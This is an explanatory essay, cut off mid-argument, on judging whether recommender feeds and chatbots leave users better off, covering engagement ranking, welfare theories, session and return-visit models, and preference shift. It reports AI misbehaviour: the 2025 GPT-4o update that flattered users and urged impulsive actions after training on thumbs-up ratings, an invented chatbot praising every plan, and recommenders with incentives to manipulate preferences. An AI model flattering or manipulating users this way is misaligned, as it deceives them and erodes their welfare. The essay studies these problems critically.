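# Assessing whether recommenders and chatbots that shape users' choices over time leave them better off

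## What a welfare assessment asks, and why clicks do not answer it

Recommender systems are the algorithms that choose and order what people see on social media, news sites, shopping sites, and music and video services. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from search because they can suggest items without a query, usually by finding patterns across users such as "people who liked this also liked that". A chatbot is a program that writes replies to what a user types. Both adapt to how people respond to them, and their output affects what people choose next. The purpose of a welfare assessment is to find out whether people who use such a system are better off over weeks or months than they would have been without it. The evidence is usually a log of choices, and most of the difficulty is in inferring from those choices how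 the system has affected people's lives.

### From past behaviour to a ranking

Engineers call the recorded use of a system engagement: clicks, likes, watch time, session length and the like. The documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed sets out how a large social network turns engagement into a ranking. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches that person's recent history of likes, replies and shares. It then collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network. To search the wider network, one neural network converts the user's history into a string of numbers, another converts every post into a string of the same length, and the software takes the posts that match the user most closely. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and muted accounts. A larger model then estimates, for each remaining post, how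 likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering, blocking and reporting. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one score:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and shares have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments (for instance, to stop one author from filling the screen), the posts with the highest scores appear at the top.

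The ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each action. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If both actions weigh 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so A ranks first. If a reply weighs 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.35, so B ranks first. The user's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the order changes because someone decided that a reply is worth more. According to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*, X left the actual weights out of the code it released in January 2026.

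Short-video feeds work similarly, but engineers rely on watch time where clips start on their own, because a click then means little. Every clip shown produces a watch time, whereas likes and comments are rare. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes an awkward distribution: many watch times are near zero because people scroll past, a few are very long, and skips, partial views, completions and replays are all mixed together.

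### Chatbots trained on approval

Training on approval puts a chatbot in a similar position to a recommender, though it has no stock of posts to rank. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for long-term well-being, describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters mark which candidate reply they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely.

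Ordinary users can supply the ratings too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it on the strength of the positive signals from users. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, had probably amplified it. OpenAI had earlier said in *Sycophancy in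 GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A feed ranks posts for each person using that person's own history, whereas a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from many users help train one model that everybody gets. Individual history can still affect a chatbot's replies through memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Unlike a feed, a chatbot also composes its output, so it isn't limited to a catalogue in what it can offer a particular person.

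### Preference and welfare

Reading engagement logs as a record of benefit relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to remove utility from economics because nobody could measure it. Later work showed that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, an economist can construct a utility function that fits them and use it to predict choices in new situations. A ranker does something similar with an engagement history.

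Beck separates this research programme from the bolder claims that choices are the only evidence economists should consider and that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. His main target is the second claim, and one standard objection to it applies directly to feeds. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly, because the choice depended on a belief as well as a preference. Similarly, a viewer who opens a clip because of a misleading title is acting on a false belief about what it contains.

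Even if we correctly infer people's preferences from their choices, we still have to establish whether satisfying those preferences improves their welfare. Welfare here means how well a person's life is going for that person, which is the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives to "well-being". Whether people's lives go better when they get what they prefer is disputed, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three families.

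The first, hedonism, holds that only experience counts and that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a feed helps people if it makes their days more pleasant overall, including the hours after they close it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give people any experiences they liked while they did nothing real. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things as well as feel as if they had.

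On preference-satisfaction theories, people are better off when they get what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories owe their current dominance to welfare economics, because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, while choices can be observed. Derek Parfit's case of addiction challenges the simple version. A drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, and it is free and always available. The addict satisfies this desire daily, yet nobody has a reason to start taking the drug. Defenders respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Fumagalli recently defended the informed version in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, but a click does not record what a person would want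 if fully informed.

According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Some lists include autonomy, which means running one's own life reflectively. Authenticity would be another candidate, and Brown argues in *Recommended Selves* (2025) that recommenders affect people's capacity to be their authentic selves, for better and for worse. Critics find objective-list theories elitist. A hybrid version partly answers them by counting the listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

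### Six months with a feed and a chatbot

Ruth, an invented user, is the running example. In January she watches about 20 minutes of short video a day and opens a chatbot twice a week, mostly to ask about an old chair she wants to repair. By the end of June she watches 70 minutes a day and uses both products daily. She says in a survey that the time was well spent.

The record is consistent with a real benefit, in which Ruth wanted the same things in June as in January and got more of them. In January the feed had little of Ruth's history. By March it had enough to find good furniture makers she would never have come across, and she watched more because the selection was better. The chatbot gave her more useful answers because it remembered which tools she owned.

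It fits a created taste equally well. The feed tried some fast before-and-after clips among the repair videos, and Ruth watched them to the end. Each clip she finished raised the estimated chance that she would finish another, so the feed showed her more. By May she was opening the app for these clips, and the chair was still in pieces. The chatbot had praised each of her plans, and she had stopped asking the neighbour who knows about wood. When the survey arrived, she answered sincerely, but she judged the six months by the taste she had by then. All of this could happen without any engineer intending it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that recommenders trained for long-run results have an incentive to manipulate preferences, and that even those trained for immediate results can cause systematic and undesirable shifts.

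The minutes, the daily visits and the survey answer are identical in both versions. Retention, which measures whether and how often people come back over weeks or months, does not distinguish them either, since Parfit's addict would have perfect retention. Proof that the feed created the taste would not settle whether the user is better off, because people often pick up good tastes from friends and teachers. A hedonist would want to know how the evenings felt. On a preference theory, somebody has to decide whether to satisfy January's wants or June's. For an objective-list theorist, the unfinished chair and the neighbour matter, and neither appears in any log.

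### Whether the field has a theory of welfare

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. They start from the field's usual account, in which a recommender estimates users' preferences and uses the estimates to find good items for them. As a justification, this account assumes that satisfying preferences makes people better off, so it needs a theory of which preferences bear on welfare. They say most of the research has no explicit and coherent theory of that kind and instead appeals vaguely to economic ideas that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. They conclude that it is open to question whether recommenders use genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences at all.

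Other work supports the diagnosis. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, find that the traditional task of "finding good items" is conceptually close to revealed preference and neglects where preferences come from and how easily they change. They are less pessimistic, and think that a broader welfare economics, one that counts creators, platforms and society as well as users, can address much of the problem. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, criticise their colleagues for treating behaviour as truth and preferences as stable. They point to the common practice of testing whether a model predicts the next click, which rewards repeating past patterns and cannot credit a better item that the user never saw. The assumption of stable preferences is also challenged in economics, where Infante, Lecouteux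 and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss what behavioural findings mean for preference satisfaction as a standard.

Some engineers try to distinguish viewers' preferences from their behaviour. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a study of YouTube Shorts, starts from the fact that the same watch time can reflect enjoyment, passive consumption or inattention. One part of the model predicts a viewer's response from the length of the clip, the viewer's general habits and the state of the session. A separate part accounts for the remainder, which the team treats as evidence of preference. In live tests, the method raised the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. This improves measurement, but it concerns one viewer and one clip at a time, and Chang and colleagues state that by "value" they do not mean long-term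 value to the user. In that respect, their work fits Khosrowi and Beck's description, because it refines the estimate of preference but leaves the link to welfare open.

But this argument only challenges the makers' justification for the product. People can be better off with a product whose makers justify it badly, so whether Ruth gained from her six months is a separate and largely empirical question.

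### The case for trusting choices

Choices are more detailed and easier to collect than any other evidence. The system already records some response to every clip, whereas only a minority of users answer surveys, and only occasionally. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that viewers' answers to a satisfaction questionnaire correlated strongly with their later behaviour, so behaviour does carry information about satisfaction. The answers were also so sparse that it was difficult to train a model on them. Probably few people would swap their feed for a random selection from the catalogue, which also suggests that choices are informative. But the questionnaire asked about the video a person had just watched, and the correlation may not hold for satisfaction over half a year.

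The strongest argument for relying on users' choices is moral. If Ruth's choices do not decide what is good for her, someone else's judgement will, and that may well be the judgement of a company with an interest in the answer. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016) proposed recommenders that support "users' better selves" and help people live the life they want. The aim is attractive, but an engineer still has to estimate what the better self wants. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder and research shows that dieting videos harm such people. They ask whether the platform should override the user's expressed wish to see those videos.

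Two replies weaken the argument from paternalism but do not refute it. First, one can judge that a person is worse off without interfering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a demanding view of the good life is compatible with a strict liberal ban on interfering in anyone's life. Second, deferring to users' choices is less neutral than it looks, because the company has already picked the options, started the next clip without asking and decided how much a reply counts relative to a like. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a system that defers to them favours that side of the person over another. Choices are therefore evidence, and often the best available, but they need interpretation.

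### Four questions

Ruth's seventy minutes a day may reflect wants she would stand by, or only the pull of one more clip. Telling the two apart requires a model of people who choose inconsistently.

How the system changed Ruth's preferences is a separate question. Its influence is the difference between how they developed and how they would have developed without it. Measuring that difference requires a baseline, such as a similar person with no feed or a different feed. Ruth's own record does not include one.

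If her preferences did change, the assessor must also say whether to judge the change by what she wanted in January, what she wants in June, or a standard that depends on neither. One candidate for such a standard is Joe Edelman's notion of meaningful choice, which is based on the things a person attends to as part of living well.

The last question is whether the measures are sound. Ruth answered the survey only once, after six months of use, and by then "well spent" may have meant something different to her than it would have in January.

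## Inferring what users want from session length and return visits

Ruth's log does not separate the minutes of video she wanted to watch from those she watched without meaning to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach. Like the host, the platform in the model wants to make people happy and judges what makes them happy by what they consume. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from a competing motive.

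### Two systems in one session

People in the model decide in two ways whether to watch another item. Kleinberg and colleagues call these system 1 and system 2, labels from psychology that they use only for convenience. With system 1, people react impulsively to the item on the screen. With system 2, they look ahead, compare the session with other uses of their time, and decide whether to open the app at all. The model takes system 2's preferences to be the person's actual preferences, which is a substantive assumption about welfare. It implies that a clip Ruth watches purely on impulse is worth nothing to her even if she laughs at it, whereas a hedonist would count her enjoyment as a benefit.

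Four quantities describe a feed and its user:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, while the person still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability that, after an item, the person still wants more. The authors call it the span of the content.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the person moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. This is the content's moreishness.

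Suppose Ruth opens the app and wants the first item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items she wants is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). She gains v and gives up W for each one, so this part of the session is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) to her on average.

At some point she has had enough, but she leaves only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. With probability p the last wanted item carries her into an unwanted one, with probability p² into two, and so on. The expected overrun is p + p² + …, which equals p/(1 − p). These items are worth nothing to system 2 and each still costs W, so the overrun costs pW/(1 − p). Adding the wanted items and the overrun gives two formulas:

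expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Net utility is how good an outcome is for someone, minus what they gave up for it. If expected net utility is negative, system 2 foresees this and the person does not open the app.

### Equal sessions and unequal benefit

Suppose an average item is worth 1.5 and the alternative is worth 1, so each wanted item brings a net gain of 0.5. On one feed, with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, users want 10 items on average and gain 5 from them, then watch 4 more on impulse and lose 4. The session lasts 14 items and leaves them ahead by 1.

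A feed with q = 13/14 and p = 0 also produces sessions of 14 items. Its users want all 14, and their net utility is 7. A company that measured only average session length would rate the two feeds equally, although one is worth seven times as much to its users.

The difficulty grows when the company starts to optimise. Suppose it keeps v, W and q at 1.5, 1 and 0.9 and tries out increasingly moreish content:

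| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions lengthen at every step until p reaches 5/6, while net utility falls from 5 to 0. Beyond that point, users would lose more from overrunning than they gain from the items they want, so they stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions is exactly the content that gives users zero net utility. The company would see months of apparent improvement, and then its keenest users would quit "cold turkey".

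Moreishness is not always harmful, because lively content can also be more valuable. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. At p = 0.5, an item is worth 1.7, the session lasts 11 items and net utility is 6, compared with 5 when there is no moreishness. Past that point, the overrun outweighs the extra value. A company that keeps pushing for longer sessions ends up near p = 0.9, with sessions of almost 19 items and no net benefit to users.

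Session length can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. With p = 0, a feed with q = 0.9 and v = 1.5 keeps people for 10 items and gives them a net value of 5, while a feed with q = 0.95 and v = 1.2 keeps them for 20 items and gives them a net value of 4. Kleinberg and colleagues' example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They show that if the content with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

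The same analysis shows that maximising session length gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Some catalogues may meet these conditions, but the model does not provide an estimate of how many, and the company cannot tell from session lengths alone whether its own does.

### Evidence beyond the length of a session

The simplest way to tell the two 14-item feeds apart is to ask people how long they had wanted to stay. Users of the moreish feed would say 10 items on average, and users of the other feed would say 14. The difference between intended and actual use is the overrun, which gives an estimate of p. Zero overrun is not a sensible goal, however, because someone who never opens the app has no overrun but doesn't benefit from the app either.

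The number of visitors is also informative, because people differ in how much their alternatives are worth. In the example, the moreish feed is worth opening only for people whose alternative is worth less than about 1.07 per item, compared with 1.5 for the other feed. If a change to the ranking lengthens sessions but reduces the number of visitors, the extra time is probably overrun.

Platforms can also test for impulsive use by changing the design. A reminder to take a break gives users a chance to decide, using system 2, whether to continue. Most people who still want more will stay, so if many leave right after the reminder, that suggests impulse was keeping them there. Autoplay does the opposite by letting users continue without deciding. If it raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

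Satisfaction surveys that check whether people are happier after longer sessions can mislead a company, because the result depends on whether q exceeds p. In the example's moreish feed, where q is 0.9 and p is 0.8, the formulas give an average net utility of 0.5 after one item, about −0.3 after eight items and about 4.4 after thirty. The longest sessions are the best because wanting tends to last longer than impulse in this feed, so very long sessions come mostly from people who wanted them. A company that found people happiest after its longest sessions could wrongly conclude that overrun was not a problem. It would learn more by comparing versions of the feed and checking whether the changes that lengthen sessions also lower satisfaction.

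The model leaves out everything that carries over from one session to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore distinguish moreishness from addiction, because models of addiction also include how past consumption changes what a person later gets from consuming or abstaining. They note that habit may play a major role in overuse and leave it to future work. They also assume that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them. If Ruth thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, she expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 4 on average, and she keeps coming back.

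### Inferring utility from return visits

If users do forecast well, their visits are better evidence of what they want than their session lengths, because in the session model users open the app only when system 2 expects to gain. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta build on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), where they propose to estimate utility from how often people return. They find the session model too crude for this because its users either come or stay away, whereas real people come more or less often depending on how satisfied they are.

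Return visits can be impulsive too, as when someone picks up the phone to check for notifications. The proposal therefore separates two effects of each session on later visits. A moreish session produces a short burst of further visits, while a useful session raises the visit rate less at first but for longer.

The mathematical tool is a Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Ruth's visit rate at time t is

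rate(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s)) ]

where the sum runs over all her earlier visits, and s is the time of each. The constant μ is the rate at which she would come regardless of past sessions. For each earlier visit, α₁ is the expected number of further visits it sets off through impulse, and α₂ is the number it sets off through utility. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the two effects fade, and the model requires β₁ to be larger.

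Most of the simulations use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. Suppose a session has α₁ = α₂ = 0.4. Immediately afterwards, impulse adds 1.6 to the visit rate and utility adds 0.4. One unit of time later, impulse adds about 0.03 and utility about 0.15, or about five times as much. Impulse and utility add the same number of visits in total, but those from impulse come sooner.

To connect visits to content, the model represents each item's features as a list of numbers. Each user has two such lists, one for moreishness and one for utility. The more closely the average item in a session matches the user's utility list, the higher that session's α₂, and the moreishness list determines α₁ in the same way. Once the company has estimated both lists, it can rank items by the utility list alone.

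This works only if the data determine the two lists uniquely, a property called identifiability. Agarwal and colleagues prove that they do under certain conditions. Only one pair of decay rates can produce a given sum of a fast-fading and a slow-fading curve, so both rates can be inferred from the shape of the sum. Variation in what the user saw then shows which features drive each effect. They also prove that maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting such a model, gives estimates that approach the true values as the data grow.

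Two of the conditions are hard to meet. Impulse and utility must decay at different rates, because otherwise timing could not separate them. The content of a session must also not depend on when the user visited before. A live feed probably violates this second condition, because it uses data from each visit to choose what to show in the next.

The team tested its method on synthetic visits generated from its own model, with 1,000 artificial items and one simulated user at a time. The method recovered the values the team had put in, and the error fell as the data grew. But when the two decay rates were equal, the estimates of both lists were very poor. Ranking by the estimated utility list gave the simulated user the highest utility possible. Ranking by the sum of both lists, which stood in for engagement, gave roughly half as much utility, even when the lists conflicted only slightly.

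These results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, which still needs testing. The amount of data required is also a concern. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, and a person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many. The paper suggests pooling the records of similar users, which would reduce the data needed from each person but also blur the differences between people that the method is supposed to find.

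### Other reasons to come back

The proof separates a fast effect from a slow one, but the paper assumes that the slow effect is utility. Its reason is that people may get bored when only engagement drives their use. The paper excludes long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may have little to do with what happens during them, and concedes that someone might keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. Based on earlier evidence that utility and retention are positively correlated, it expects return visits to give better "directional" information than engagement does, at least across many users.

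Habit is the most obvious threat to the assumption. Suppose a run of moreish evenings in March gets Ruth into the routine of opening the app whenever she waits for the kettle. The routine may last for months, long after the impulsive visits have faded. The method would detect a slow effect following sessions full of before-and-after clips and classify the clips as useful to her.

People also return because they have nowhere else to go, or because their friends expect them to be there. Ruth's furniture group might post its meeting times only on one network. A steady reason like this would mostly raise μ, the constant part of the visit rate, and have little effect on the ranking. Obligations would affect the ranking more if particular sessions created them, for example when a friend sends a clip and expects an answer. In a plain count of returning users, both kinds of visit look like satisfaction.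 Economists have used field experiments to study such social traps, in which people may use a product mainly because others do.

The opposite error is also possible, because some of the most useful sessions remove the reason to come back. If the chatbot explains how to reglue a loose joint and Ruth finishes the chair, she has no more questions about it, whereas vague advice brings her back every evening for a week. A measure based on returns would favour the vague advice.

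Retention is still some evidence that users benefit. Few people would keep opening an app for years if they got nothing from it and could easily leave, and a wave of departures should worry a company however long its sessions are. But returns are better evidence of benefit where leaving is easy, habits are weak and the need recurs. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could raise its number of daily active users, the most common retention target, by making every session leave users wanting so much more that their normally short bursts of impulsive visits never stop.

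### What a recommendation displaces

W is a fixed number in the session model, but in life the alternative to a feed may be a gambling site or an hour's study, and what counts as a good recommendation depends on which it is. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) model this dependence in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

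Each item in their model has an enrichment value, which is what the user gets from consuming it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. Users pick the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a user gives to enrichment when choosing. Suppose Ruth's λ is 0.25 and she has the following options on an ordinary evening. The values are invented.

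| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary on joinery | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Lively repair show | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Before-and-after clips | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Phone game, outside the app | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If the app recommends only the documentary, Ruth plays the game and gets 1. If it recommends the repair show, she watches it and gets 5. If it offers the show and the clips together, she takes the clips and gets 2, so the extra option has made her worse off. That cannot happen in a standard model of choice, where people ignore an option they do not want. In the model used here, the loss has no upper limit, because a tempting enough item can displace anything.

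Suppose the alternative is the half-finished chair, with an enrichment of 9, a temptation of 2.5 and a choice score of about 4.1. The repair show would keep her from it and leave her 4 points worse off. The best recommendation is the documentary, because she will turn it down and go to the workshop.

Kleinberg and colleagues reach a related result for sites that show several thumbnails. If each of ten thumbnails has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive choice, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. A wider selection gives system 2 better options but makes it less likely that system 2 will make the choice. The number of thumbnails that maximises viewing therefore tends to exceed the number that is best for users, though Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where it was lower.

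Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item that maximises the user's expected enrichment, whether it comes from that item or from the alternative. The proof assumes that the company knows every value in the model except which alternative is available at that moment. In practice, the company would have to estimate these values. Anwar and colleagues propose combining users' choices with their ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing one. They suggest using short surveys to find out how enriching users' alternatives are, which the company would also need to know.

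In simulations, the strategy did better than its rivals, including ranking by enrichment alone and ranking by predicted clicks. A further test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data didn't record what users had been offered, so the team simulated the offers and the later choices, and treated each rating as a pure measure of enrichment. No live users took part in either test. The model also applies best to services where people choose what to watch, because in a scrolling feed users consume almost everything the system recommends.

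Its most useful point for a welfare assessment is that the effect of time spent on an app depends on what that time displaces. An hour with the same clips can help Ruth on an evening when she would have gambled and harm her on one when she would have worked on the chair, but the app's log looks the same in both cases.

### A loss without temptation

Users can lose out even if they always choose what is best for them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, describe a service that offers two items per round, drawn from popular and niche types. Everyone likes popular items moderately. Niche items have a high value for a few fans and a slightly negative value for everyone else, averaging zero across users. For example, if one user in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that user and −1 to the others, while a popular item is worth 1 to everybody. Users'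 tastes also vary slightly and randomly from item to item, so they do not always make the same choice.

With two popular items on offer, users pick one of them in about 84% of rounds and otherwise do something else. If the service replaces one with a niche item, users who aren't fans of it pick either item in only about 76% of rounds. Fans pick one nearly every time, but this raises engagement by at most 16 percentage points, and only for very few people. When fans are rare enough, the service maximises engagement by never showing niche items, so it never finds out who the fans are.

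Engagement counts every choice equally, however much the item is worth to the user. Besbes and colleagues compare a policy that always shows popular items with an exploring policy that starts by showing one item of each type. After each choice, the exploring policy updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be a fan, and it switches to popular items only if that estimate falls below its starting level. When each round counts 99% as much as the one before, the exploring policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%.

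The size of that gain depends on an assumption about fans. The rarer they are in this model, the more each of them values niche items, so a tiny group accounts for almost the whole increase while everyone else loses a little utility during the exploration. Other simulations used different distributions of taste, which the service did not know in advance. In many of them, exploration still raised utility with little loss of engagement.

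The users Besbes and colleagues describe have no self-control problem, so break reminders and limits on autoplay would not help them. They would also look content by the measures discussed so far, because they return, accept most of what they see, and would not report staying longer than they intended. If the feed never showed Ruth a channel on Windsor chairs that she would have loved, neither her log nor her survey answer would reveal the loss.

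### Retention as a company's target

Companies already optimise for return visits, though mainly for different reasons from Agarwal and colleagues. Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has published detailed accounts of how it does this. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) call retention "an important business objective" because it drives growth and revenue. They use returns to saved content as a signal because they think these returns often reflect satisfaction.

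Their method adds one prediction to the ranking formula: the probability that a user will save a Pin and then revisit it. A user revisits a Pin by seeing it again in their own collection on the same day, even while scrolling past, or by tapping on it there within a week. In a two-month experiment in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, the group with the new ranking had 0.10% more active users, spent 0.39% more total time on the service and had 0.41% more sessions of at least five minutes. Because the team assigned users to the two rankings, the new ranking very probably caused these increases. Why people came back is less clear. Jiang and colleagues list notifications, interface design and changes in what users are looking for as possible influences on revisits, and note that people who revisit early may simply be more active to begin with.

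In their breakdown by topic, users saved Pins about crafts, parenting and health relatively often but revisited them relatively seldom. The researchers observe that these topics call for more practice in real life. Beauty, architecture and art showed the opposite pattern. Under the new ranking, saves rose most in topics with high predicted revisits, such as beauty and entertainment, and tended to fall in those with the lowest, including health and finance. A repair guide that Ruth saved, followed straight away and never looked at again would earn no credit for a revisit.

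A newer system uses a wider set of signals. Return visits are rare and come late, so in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour within a session that predicts them. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week and asked what distinguished the roughly 4% who went on to use Pinterest at least three days a week for two weeks. Saving Pins and following long chains of related Pins, which the team calls a "rabbit hole", were among the best predictors. Light browsing across many topics was a poor predictor after the team controlled for how much people had seen.

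The resulting ranking rewards deeper sessions and interest in new kinds of content, and it penalises Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. In one month-long test, the penalty raised total time by 0.35% and lowered the rates at which users hid or reported content. An earlier version used the same time limit for everyone, and retention fell among less active users until the team adjusted it. In a separate test, rewarding deeper sessions raised weekly active users by about 0.1%.

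Some of these changes may well have helped users. They hid and reported fewer Pins, which suggests they saw less unwanted content, and the reward for new interests resembles the exploration that Besbes and colleagues recommend. But the approach reverses the reasoning behind the Hawkes model, in which Agarwal and colleagues turned to return visits because long sessions are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues reward deep sessions because they predict return visits. They describe deeper actions leading to longer sessions, then to faster revisits and higher retention, and acknowledge that their evidence for this sequence is observational.

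Habit and content that is hard to stop viewing could produce the same chain. Wang and colleagues use the term "long-term user value", but the outcomes they report are sessions, time, active users and actions on the site. They count a session as "successful" if it includes at least one action such as a search, a save or a closer look at a Pin. A session would therefore count as successful even if Ruth opened one Pin, watched clips for an hour and regretted it.

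## How systems change what users want, and how the change is detected

The models of sessions and return visits treat a user's tastes as fixed quantities to be inferred. On a real feed, tastes can also change, partly in response to what the feed shows. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, describe this as a loop. A recommender shows Ruth some items, and she responds according to her current interests. Her clicks, ratings and viewing times become training data for the next version of the model. What she saw and did may also have changed her interests, and so her responses to the next set of items, which become training data too.

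Rakova and Chowdhury draw this loop in two ways, one with the user supervising the model and the other with the model supervising the user. Both fit the same sequence of events. If the model's predictions about Ruth steadily improve, the model may have learned more about her, or she may have become more predictable, and we cannot tell which from her log.

### Four routes from exposure to a changed choice

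Ruth may have learned what is available. In February the feed shows her a video on steam-bending, which she had never heard of, and she starts looking for more. Her choices change, although she still wants to make well-made furniture. This is often a benefit, provided that what she learns is true. But a feed full of ten-second restorations could lead her to believe the work is quick, and she might then give up on the chair when it takes longer than she expected.

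Habituation changes how she responds to things she already knows. Fast clips that felt hectic in January feel normal by May, and the ten-minute explanations that used to hold her attention seem slow. Her options and information may not have changed. This is the clearest case of a preference shift, though the other routes can produce the same rise in clip viewing.

Sometimes a system changes a user's recorded preferences, possibly without changing their tastes. Many sites display a predicted rating before someone watches a film and ask for the person's own rating afterwards. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues call the displayed prediction's effect on the later rating "preference pollution". Designers usually treat that later rating as an independent measure of what the person thought and train the next model on it.

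A recommender can also alter choices by narrowing the options, since people mostly pick from what they see near the top of a list. If Ruth never clicks on woodturning videos, she may dislike them or never have come across them. Engineers can partly correct for this uneven exposure by weighting each response by the inverse of the probability of observing it. If the system had a 50% chance of getting Ruth's rating of a clip and a 5% chance of getting her rating of a documentary, the first rating counts twice and the second twenty times. The estimates become erratic when the probabilities are small, and weighting cannot recover her response to something she had no chance of seeing.

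Recommenders do not always narrow what people see. Rakova and Chowdhury cite an analysis of MovieLens in which people who followed recommendations saw a slightly more diverse set of films than people who didn't. The analysis left out everyone who followed recommendations only some of the time.

The company could help to distinguish between these routes by suddenly offering Ruth a wider selection. Her choices would probably change at once if a narrow selection had been the cause, and slowly or not at all if she had become habituated.

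### Influence and its baseline

Influence is a difference from how preferences would have developed without the system, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define it formally. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. Over H steps, the person passes through a series of states θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁. Chance plays a part, so each way of running the system gives a probability distribution over such series. The system influences the person if

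P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | system) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction)

where "inaction" means that the system does nothing at every step.

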